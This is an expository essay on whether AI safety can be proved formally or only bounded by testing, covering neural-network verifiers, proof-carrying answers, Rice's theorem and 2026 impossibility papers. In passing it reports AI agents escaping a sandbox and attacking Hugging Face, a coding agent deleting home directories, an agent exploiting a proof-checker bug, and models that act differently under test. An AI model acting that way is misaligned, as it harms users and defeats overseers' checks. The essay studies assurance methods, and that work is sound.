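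Soares concluded that extensive testing is "essential, but not sufficient" for systems smarter than people. He wanted developers also to understand how the search works and why it should produce only satisfactory solutions, but he didn't ask for a complete proof. In a later exchange, he wrote that he didn't expect such a system's code to have to be bug-free or proven safe before it was worth running.

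Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way. A powerful and hostile AI system may find that way. It could also manipulate the evidence that people rely on and the beliefs they form from it, but it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false statement. Proofs are also easy to check. One checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of code.

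Even given Gödel's theorem, the lack of a known proof is little evidence that a system is unsafe. If a property holds for every one of a finite number of inputs, checking them one by one proves it. But a language model that reads prompts of 1,000 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens, has $10^{5000}$ possible prompts, so this proof exists in principle but nobody could write it down. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having a proof. Their case depends on the claim that people couldn't know it was safe without one, because a clever adversary can fake every other kind of evidence.

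### Confidence without proof

In 2019, researchers debating the question on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, distinguished two claims that people often confuse. The first is that the stakes make it irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof. The second is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without a proof. It's possible to accept the first claim and reject the second, but only the second would make proof a practical necessity.

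The main disagreement was about whether smaller failures would come before a disaster. The optimists expected any cause of disaster to produce milder failures in weaker systems, which developers would notice and fix. The other side replied that a weak system might pursue a good substitute for the intended goal, then find loopholes in the substitute once it became more capable. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's 2026 cyber test look like an early and survivable warning, but they can't show that every dangerous failure will come with one.

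One participant pointed out that people are often confident for reasons other than proof or trial and error. A traveller can be sure of boarding a flight without a proof and without first learning from many missed flights. The reply was that nobody can say exactly why such everyday confidence is justified, so nobody knows which other cases it extends to. With flights, much of the justification probably comes from the long record of other people boarding them, and a new kind of AI system has no such record.

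Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, took a position between the two sides in his assessment of MIRI's research. He agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident in it. But he gave MIRI's attempt to describe ideal reasoning mathematically only about a 10% chance of helping significantly. He hadn't found a case in which a complete theory of that kind had prevented or fixed a problem in a real AI system. He had more hope for training systems to reason in ways that people approve of and to consult people in unfamiliar situations, though the developer would still have to test whether that training had worked.

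Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library called Hypothesis, argues on practical grounds against relying on proof in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal verification in a portfolio of methods, but thinks an AI model's weights are far too complicated for it. He also objects that when a proof is based on a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent that time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

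His own library does property-based testing, which doesn't require a full specification of the program. A programmer writes down something that should always be true, and the library generates random inputs and looks for a violation. For the office assistant, the programmer might write "no file's contents disappear without approval". The library would then try thousands of requests on folders with empty files, duplicate names and shortcuts to other folders.

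Random trials find many failures that a list of hand-written tests would miss, but they don't address the fourth premise. If the generator never produces a shared cloud folder, no number of trials will reveal that the assistant deletes files from one.

### What a neural-network verifier does

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for all of those inputs. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero:

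$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The developer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity:

1. Both $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum $y$ therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so this attempt fails. The property is still true, because $y$ is the distance between the two inputs and can't exceed 1. The method's bound was too high because it treated the units separately, without using the fact that they can't both be positive at once.

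A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$, which is the straight line joining the ends of the curve. Using that line for both units gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1$$

The inputs cancel, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. If straight lines aren't accurate enough, the verifier can split the problem into cases. When $x_1\ge x_2$, the second unit is zero and $y$ is at most 1. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped.

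A network with $n$ units that could each be either zero or positive may have $2^n$ cases to check, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units. Good bounds settle huge numbers of cases at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always find one or rule them all out quickly.

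The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and ask whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies them all. A simplified version of the construction goes like this:

1. Give the network an input $x$ between 0 and 1 for each letter. Two ReLU units can compute $|2x-1|$, which equals 1 only when $x$ is exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true).
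2. For each clause, write $x$ for a letter and $1-x$ for its negation, and call the three values $a$, $b$ and $c$. Compute $1-\max(0,\,1-a-b-c)$. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
3. Add up all these values. None can exceed 1, so the total can equal the number of letters plus the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution.

If a verifier could always decide quickly whether the output can reach that total, it could also quickly solve every such puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can do that. Trained networks may be easier to verify than these artificial ones. Katz and colleagues' program proved properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU units each.

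### How large a network can verifiers handle?

An annual competition gives a fair picture of progress in neural network verification. The 2026 event included 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting into cases. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

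| Network | Task | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and the tools don't solve every problem. Llama-3.1-8B, itself a small language model, is about 58 times as large as the largest of these networks. The VGGNet16 problems also vary greatly in difficulty. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, some allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 pixel values. A proof that covers changes to one pixel applies to a tiny share of possible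 images, however large the network is.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have the same kind of design as language models and are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16. Even so, their proposers thought verification was hard enough that the models had to be shrunk to two or three layers. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do, which makes it harder to keep the verifier's bounds tight.

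Some tools use statistical methods when proof would take too much computation. Ladner and colleagues say that NNV, which came fifth, includes a sampling method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox tests carefully chosen inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs, and may then report that a property holds. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, meaning they could be wrong.

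Formal proofs also require trust in the tools that produce them. When two tools give conflicting results, the competition requires a counterexample from the one that reports a violation, and the organisers check it by running the network. The rules require no similar certificate from a tool that reports a proof. If a bug produces a false proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, it will earn full points. One of the benchmarks is designed to test the verifiers themselves.

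Tegmark and Omohundro propose to avoid the problem of size by replacing the network with code that can be verified. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. Under their proposal, AI systems would extract the algorithm, rewrite it as code and prove that the code meets its specification. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that parts of their proposal don't exist yet, and the biggest missing part is the ability to turn a large language model into readable code.

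### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

The closest work to such an extraction uses an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. Running the model on every possible list proves such a limit, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 this takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million. A researcher who understands how the model compares numbers can treat many lists together and get a much shorter proof.

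Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and a more accurate explanation gave a tighter limit on accuracy. But shorter proofs tended to guarantee less accuracy than the models had. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the trained weights that no explanation covers, because a proof has to assume that they all reduce accuracy as much as possible.

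Suppose an output depends on the sum of 10,000 unexplained terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the terms will typically add up to about 1 in either direction, but a proof that doesn't use the individual signs must allow for a total of 100. ARC's mechanistic estimates, unlike proofs, can assume that unexplained terms mostly cancel until there is evidence that they don't. This makes the estimates much more accurate in most networks, but they lack a proof's guarantee.

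Later work extended the method to other small networks, but the proofs still required a lot of computation. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. A proof based on their explanation of the networks ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For a model with $10^{5000}$ possible prompts, a practical proof would have to be faster than trying every prompt by a factor with thousands of digits.

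### What a proof leaves open

A proof establishes that a formal description of the system satisfies a formal statement. The developer still has to show that the statement expresses what they meant and that the description matches the real system and its surroundings.

The first gap appears even for simple classifiers. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a network recognises one in every possible photograph. In many verification competition problems, the task is instead to determine whether the network's answer stays the same when someone slightly alters a particular image. A network can pass this check even when its answer is wrong. For the office assistant, "the file's earlier contents are unrecoverable" could have an exact definition, but "the user has approved the loss" depends on what people mean by their words.

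One contributor to the 2019 discussion applied this to the most ambitious proofs. Translating "running this system will be beneficial" into mathematics is informal and error-prone, and the only check on the result is that competent people look for flaws in it and find none. They could instead spend the same effort looking for flaws in the AI system. A definition is much smaller than a whole system, so there is less to inspect, but the developer has to spend resources on the proof and may have to choose a less capable design to make one possible.

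The second gap is between the description and the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

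Dickson is particularly sceptical about Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety before they operate. Proving that an arbitrary new sequence can't harm people would require predicting how it behaves in a human body. In 2022 an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

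This is a strong objection to proving that a sequence is harmless, but it doesn't apply to narrower properties. A machine might come with a proof that it never makes a sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. That proof requires no model of the body because it concerns only strings of letters and the machine's software. But it wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. A response to Dickson's essay makes the same point, that some of what advocates of proof have in mind is narrower than what he attacks.

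Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is easy to prove. He also argued that physicists already know all the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have precise models built on them. He expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. He accepted that testing could bound the failure rate when real use resembles the tests, but said it could not when attackers search for unusual inputs.

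He is right about attackers, and designing for proof has worked well for software. But knowing the basic laws of physics doesn't provide a usable model of a human body, and better theorem provers help mainly with deduction. Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with deduction, but objects that the hardest work is building the model, collecting the data for it and defining harm.

The problem remains even when no biology is involved. Another participant in the discussion considered a program that sends ordinary requests to other computers, one of which has an undiscovered bug that those requests trigger. A programmer could prove a great deal about what the program itself does, but to prove that it never causes damage elsewhere, they would need the code of every system it might contact.

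The third gap is that most verification methods reason about exact numbers, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because there isn't enough precision to store the 1. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance when checking counterexamples. In principle, one tool could therefore prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules removed that tolerance for counterexamples that can overrule a proof, and required a specific software version for checking them. The result in borderline cases can still depend on how the machine does the arithmetic.

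A proof based on exact numbers can still hold for a real model despite rounding if it has a comfortable margin, and some tools account for rounding. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in saying that such conclusions are irrelevant to real models. But a customer also has to know that the system they are using is the one the proof describes. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to confirm this, and that physical equipment would need continual inspection.

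Proof works best where all three gaps are small, as with arithmetic on a chip. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to get some divisions wrong, about one in 9 billion by the company's estimate. Random testing would need about 27 billion divisions for a 95% chance of finding the fault. In 2023 engineers reported proving a 64-bit division design correct in 7.5 hours of computing. Trying all $2^{128}$ pairs of numbers at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Even so, chip designers usually prove only parts of a design and rely on simulated tests for the whole.

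### Proving each answer instead of the model

A developer can also leave the model unverified and require a proof of each answer. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, developers could require even a system that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for every action it recommends. The user then needs to trust only the program that checks the proofs.

Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As evidence, it supplies the numbers 1 and −1. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that

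$$1\times212+(-1)\times159=53$$

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must divide the left side, and so must divide 53. This means no common divisor can be larger than 53. The check takes a few steps of arithmetic, and it cannot accept a wrong answer, even from a highly capable or adversarial model.

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to do this and called it a self-proving model. When they trained it on examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof about 60% of the time. This rose to about 96% when the examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation. These figures measure how often the model is useful, but the guarantee against accepting a wrong answer comes from the checker and holds for every input. The user therefore knows when the model has failed to give an acceptable answer, which isn't the case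 for an ordinary model with 96% accuracy.

Testing is still needed to estimate how often the model will succeed, but a misleading test does much less harm. If the inputs change after release, the model may more often fail to prove its answers, and the user will notice at once. The same is true if it has a hidden trigger or behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Some claims have no short written proof but can be proved interactively, with the checker asking questions. For example, suppose a model outputs the claim that two road networks have different patterns of connections, meaning that no renaming of the towns would make the networks identical. To check this, the user secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its towns, and asks the model which one it was. If the patterns differ, a capable model can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled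 version contains no clue, so the model can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

The user never has to solve the problem, and the bound on the error comes from random choices that the user makes and keeps secret. In theory, interactive proofs cover every exactly defined problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the model may need more computing than is feasible to answer the questions.

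Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day (2024) study neural interactive proofs, in which the checker is a neural network too. They experimented with a problem much like the road-network problem and with language models that judge whether code is correct. A trained checker can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write an exact one. But a theorem no longer guarantees that it will reject every false claim, because a capable model may find an argument that fools it. So the developer has to test the checker, including with models trained to deceive it.

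Individual answers to a task can be proved correct only if someone can state exactly what a correct answer is and check the evidence with reasonable effort.

| Task | Evidence from the model | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a large number | The factors | Multiplies them and tests that each is prime |
| Prove a theorem | A formal proof | Checks each step |
| Plan a staff rota | The rota | Checks every rule about shifts and rest |
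| Find the cheapest rota | The rota and a proof that no cheaper one exists | Checks both, though the proof may be very long |
| Write a script that tidies a folder | The script and a proof that it changes only approved files | Checks the proof before running the script |
| Summarise a contract fairly | No known form of proof | Relies on a person or another model |

The folder script shows how this could help the office assistant. In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent ran commands that deleted users' home directories. A checker that required proof that every deleted path was inside an approved folder would have refused to run those commands. Proof is also more flexible than a simple gate, because it can let a complicated script run without asking the user about every file. The checker would still need a correct list of approved files and an accurate model of how the operating system handles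 paths and shortcuts.

The assistant would also have to get that list from the user's instructions. If the user writes "clear out the old drafts" and the assistant puts the signed contract on the list, the script will delete the contract even though the proof is valid. One remedy is to show the user the list before the script runs, because checking whether the files are the right ones is easier than working out what the user meant. This works for a dozen files, but few people would read a list of 4,000.

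## Is testing compatible with the view that a trained model is a learned program?

A trained neural network is a fixed list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. This makes it a program, although nobody wrote it. The computation hypothesis is the view that a trained model is a learned program and that its properties are facts about the computation it performs. The term has no settled meaning.

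On this view, whether the office assistant ever deletes a file without approval is the same kind of fact as whether a sorting program ever puts two names in the wrong order. People usually establish such facts by proof, so it can seem odd to give a failure rate and a confidence level instead. The program either has the property or lacks it, and chance doesn't seem to be involved.

### A modest form and a strong form

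The modest form of the hypothesis is only that the model runs some program that training selected, which hardly anyone would dispute. The strong form adds that the program's behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding out what the program does takes much less computation than running it.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), comes close to defending the strong form. He trained systems small enough to display as pictures, including a cellular automaton, which is a row of coloured cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern would last exactly 40 steps and then die out. He started with a rule that did nothing and repeatedly changed one of its 27 entries at random, discarding any change that took the lifetime further from 40. This worked, and different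 runs found different rules, none with a mechanism an engineer would recognise. In a similar experiment with a target of 50 steps, one well-placed change could reach the target, but the random changes usually missed that solution and found complicated ones.

Wolfram concludes that machine learning mostly picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. His experiments show that this can happen, but not that it always does, and failing to see a mechanism in a picture doesn't prove there isn't one. Gross and colleagues understood their small transformers' method of finding the largest number in a list well enough to shorten a proof about the models. Nobody has established the strong form for large language models, so it's worth checking each kind of claim under both forms.

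### Sampling a program's inputs

A statistical certificate survives both forms because its probability comes from the inputs and not from the program. Keep the model fixed, and treat any random numbers it uses as part of the input. Each input then either causes a failure or doesn't, as a matter of logic. If $F$ is the set of inputs that cause a failure and $D$ is the distribution the tester samples, the failure rate is

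$$r=\Pr_{x\sim D}(x\in F)$$

and $n$ independent draws all miss $F$ with probability $(1-r)^n$. The calculation is the same however complicated $F$ is, and nobody needs to be able to predict which inputs belong to it.

Prime numbers work the same way. Of the numbers from 1 to a million, 78,498 are prime, or 7.85%, and chance plays no part in which ones. Without any theory of where primes occur, someone could estimate that percentage well by picking 3,000 of the numbers at random and finding that about 235 are prime.

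Simple programs can have failures that are hard to foresee. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (Wolfram, 2026) gives an example using a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine seems to add 1 to any number. It gets every input from 0 to 14 right, but it turns 15 into 20, and it goes wrong again at 31, 47 and every later number of the form $16k-1$. Testing the 15 inputs from 0 to 14 finds no failures, but 15 tests drawn at random from a large range have a 62% chance of finding one, and 47 tests have a 95% chance, even if the tester knows nothing about how the machine works.

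Wolfram warns against concluding that a program will always do what it has done so far. In his experience, an exception often turns up after thousands, millions or even trillions of consistent cases. This is a good reason not to claim that a program never fails, but it doesn't contradict a statistical bound on how often it fails. If the first failure comes after a trillion random tests, that is consistent with an earlier 95% bound of 3 in a trillion on the failure rate. He also says that calculating the chance of hitting a bug assumes "a certain uniformity and independence". The zero-failure bound only requires the test inputs to be drawn independently, which the tester can ensure by choosing them at random, so it holds however the bugs are clustered.

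His point about the source of the randomness is more important. Computers usually generate "random" inputs with a formula, so a program could in principle detect the formula's pattern and behave differently on those inputs. A tester can avoid this by using a physical source of randomness.

The tester also has to stop each run at some point. Wolfram describes a short expression whose evaluation looks endless but halts after 137,356,329 steps. For a program like that, a certificate covers only what happens within the time limit. One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so the time limit matters mainly for agents that keep working in a loop.

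### One altered input among N

Universal claims don't follow from samples under either form of the hypothesis. Suppose someone takes a program that always behaves well and alters it on one of its $N$ possible inputs, chosen at random. A tester tries the inputs in random order without repeating any. The altered input is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the average number of tests needed to reach it is

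$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N}=\frac{N+1}{2}$$

or about half of all the inputs. Choosing the next test in light of the earlier answers doesn't help. Until the tester reaches the altered input, every answer matches the original program's and gives no clue about where to look.

Half of all 64-bit inputs is about $9.2\times10^{18}$, so at a billion tests per second, the search would take about 292 years on average. For an assistant with $10^{5000}$ possible prompts, the search is impossible in practice.

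A statistical certificate for the altered program could still be correct, even though the universal claim is false. If every input is equally likely, the failure rate is only $1/N$, far below any bound that testing could establish. This doesn't depend on irreducibility, because the original program can be as simple as you like and the alteration needs only one extra line that checks for a particular input.

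### What irreducibility does to proofs

Testing runs the program, so 3,000 tests require 3,000 runs whether or not the answers could be found with less computation. A proof that covers every input and an estimate calculated from the weights are both shortcuts. If the strong form is true, it is a bigger problem for these methods than for testing.

Even so, a program can be unpredictable in most respects and still have some properties that are easy to prove. Wolfram calls these "pockets of computational reducibility". For example, he describes two cellular automata that seem to turn any block of $n$ cells into a block of $2n$, both producing complicated patterns along the way. He tested the first for sizes up to 100,000 and found no errors, but he has no argument that one will never occur. In the second, the pattern has an outer edge that never moves outwards, so the pattern can't spread. Wolfram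 showed that this edge must keep moving inwards until the pattern settles, which proves that the second automaton always doubles its input.

In places Wolfram goes further and claims that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything computationally significant. He reasons that there would be no point in running a program if you could foresee everything it would do. But a proof of correctness doesn't require that much foresight. You can prove that a sorting program always puts names in order without knowing which name will come ten-thousandth. Engineers have also proved an operating-system kernel and a compiler correct, and people still need to run both.

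Wolfram writes of neural networks, "I don't think one can expect to be sure of anything." He may be right, but this isn't an objection to statistical certificates, because they don't provide certainty.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem (1953) as a reason nobody can verify an AI system. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

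The theorem builds on Alan Turing's proof that no method can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. File deletion illustrates the argument, although strictly the theorem covers a program's results and not its actions along the way. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, we could use it to decide whether any program $M$ halts. We would write a new program that simulates $M$ without touching any files and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when $M$ halts, so a checker that always worked would contradict Turing's proof and cannot exist.

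The argument depends on programs that can run without limit. An ordinary neural network accepts a finite number of inputs and finishes each pass in a fixed number of steps, so trying every input would decide any such property of it. Nobody could try $10^{5000}$ prompts, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required, not logical impossibility. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* credits Borchert and Stephan with starting the search for a version of the theorem for Boolean circuits, which also have finitely many inputs. The known hardness of verifying ReLU networks also concerns the amount of computation required.

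Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A developer can still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if they designed it with the proof in mind.

### Two impossibility papers from 2026

Two 2026 preprints use results of this kind to argue that certain methods cannot establish AI safety. Neither lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties:

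- soundness, meaning that it never certifies a misaligned system
- completeness, meaning that it certifies every aligned system
- tractability, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

The first of the paper's two main theorems relies on the hardness of verifying ReLU networks and, for designs that can simulate any computer, on Rice's theorem. Agarwal accepts that today's language models aren't strictly such designs, because they have fixed context windows and limited precision. The second theorem relies on the fact that a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. An aligned system and a misaligned one might give the same answers on all of them, and the procedure would then have to reach the same verdict on both.

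Both theorems have the same conclusion, that no procedure can have all three properties. The first proves less than Agarwal claims, because the hardness result covers only certain conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, not every non-trivial property. For example, giving a positive output when all inputs are zero is a non-trivial property by the paper's definition, but running the network once is enough to check it.

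The proof of the second theorem has a bigger gap. Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the model itself, but the proof gives it only the model's answers to queries. In the paper's running example, a model outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A procedure that can read the model can look up $\theta$. Even without reading the model, a procedure can determine whether it is aligned with a single query at 0.05, unless $\theta$ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal argues that no finite set of queries can tell $\theta=0.04$ from $\theta=0.06$, but the argument uses only queries outside the interval between those values.

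Access to the weights also undermines Agarwal's claim that the two barriers are independent. If computers could solve NP-complete problems quickly, they could also verify ReLU networks quickly from the weights, and the limit on queries wouldn't matter.

The proof also has a smaller gap. Agarwal assumes that, for any finite set of inputs, two systems exist that agree on those inputs but have different alignment scores. The proof needs one score above the pass mark and one below, but scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would satisfy the assumption and could both pass. This gap closes if we assume instead that, for every aligned system and every finite set of inputs, some misaligned system gives the same answers on those inputs. A sound tester who sees only the answers could then never certify any system. This is the earlier argument about one altered input, which is correct.

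Agarwal also reports an experiment in which a standard verifier was used to try to prove that a small trained network's output stays above 0.5 throughout a square region. It succeeded for boxes covering up to 49% of the region but not for the whole. The verifier fell short because its bounds are loose, although Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the theory. The network has two inputs and 32 ReLU units, which divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact method could check each piece separately.

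The paper's argument still allows many forms of certification. Developers can give up tractability and use slow, exact verifiers on small networks, or give up completeness and prove a property for a limited range of inputs. They can also replace soundness with a limit on the probability of certifying a misaligned system, which is close to a statistical certificate. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim specify which of the three properties it relaxes, what it covers and what it leaves out.

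Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, build on standard results, and their proofs hold. They distinguish two kinds of statement, which logicians call Σ1 and Π1. "This program has an exploit" is Σ1 because it is true if even one input breaks the program, and running the program on that input confirms it. "This program is safe" is Π1, a claim about every input and every number of steps, so no single run can confirm it.

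They apply this to two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, many with proofs that a computer can check. To succeed, the model needed only one valid proof of each theorem and the agents needed only one way out, but the sandbox was safe only if there was no way out.

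Kang and Kim's main result is that any automatic tester that proposes inputs, runs them and eventually stops will wrongly report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list those programs in a table and check the table first. The tester and the table together would then decide safety for every program, which is impossible. Using a better AI model to propose the inputs changes the order in which the tester tries them, but not this conclusion.

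The theorem is about an infinite collection of programs and doesn't show how likely the tester is to be wrong about a particular one. Kang and Kim also accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, which have finite memory. But they argue that a real machine has far too many states for anyone to check, so the defender is in practically the same position.

Their negative conclusion about testing also depends on how they define assurance. They count a statement as assured only if a derivation of it is available, and they allow no degrees of assurance. By that definition, 3 million clean tests give a developer no assurance about the next input, and the tested system is at best a "lucky guesser". But if the next input comes from the distribution the developer sampled, the tests support an upper bound on the probability that it will cause a failure.

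Kang and Kim object to treating independence as an axiom. Their criticism is fair when someone merely assumes that past users' requests were independent, but drawing test inputs at random from a fixed collection makes the draws independent. The assumption that future inputs will resemble that collection is much harder to defend, and it clearly fails when agents are searching for a way out of a sandbox.

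When a system contains an agent, Kang and Kim recommend designing the system so that its safety can be proved before release. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Confidence in the proof still depends on the program that checks it. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several bugs that let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had exploited one of these bugs to derive a contradiction.

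### Can reading the program beat running it?

A tester who sees only the program's answers needs about $N/2$ runs to find one altered input. A developer who reads the code could find it much faster, perhaps in seconds if the code contains the line "if the input is 8317, delete the folder".

*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, to compare querying a sealed box with reading its contents. Finding out whether a sealed box with $n$ input bits ever outputs 1 can take $2^n$ queries. When the circuit can be read, the same question is called the Circuit Satisfiability problem. Most researchers believe that solving it takes at least about $2^{\alpha n}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $\alpha$ above zero. Reading could still take far less work than querying. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, then $2^{\alpha n}$ would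 be about 1,000 for 100 input bits, compared with about $10^{30}$ queries. But for unrestricted circuits, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every input.

A developer may not need to solve the worst case if surprising properties always have a reason that someone could point out. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Take a reversible circuit $C$ that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm $V$ that receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

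- for every $C$ with the property $P(C)$, there is a $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C,\pi)=1$
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

ARC suggests a random circuit with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates each. Every gate is picked at random from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits, and the wires between layers are connected at random.

The property would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit like that. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

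$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n=10$, we would expect 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of having none is about 1 in $10^{445}$. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an ending of $n$ zeros into $n$ ones. The advice string could simply be this explanation.

ARC's first version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property of always outputting 1. ARC abandoned that version partly because testing made it too easy. The algorithm could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any explanation. In the current version, a typical circuit violates the property on only about one in $2^n$ of the relevant inputs, so for large $n$ a few random runs would almost never find a violation.

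Deciding $P(C)$ is at least as hard as deciding whether an ordinary circuit ever outputs 1. Given any circuit $B$ with $n$ input bits, we can build a reversible circuit $C$ whose input has three $n$-bit parts, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and which changes nothing if $B(x)=1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $B(x)=0$. An input ending in $n$ zeros keeps that ending only when $B(x)=1$, so $P(C)$ holds exactly when $B$ never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round, but its conclusion is right.) If the conjecture required 100% of random circuits instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true claim that a circuit never outputs 1 has a short proof.

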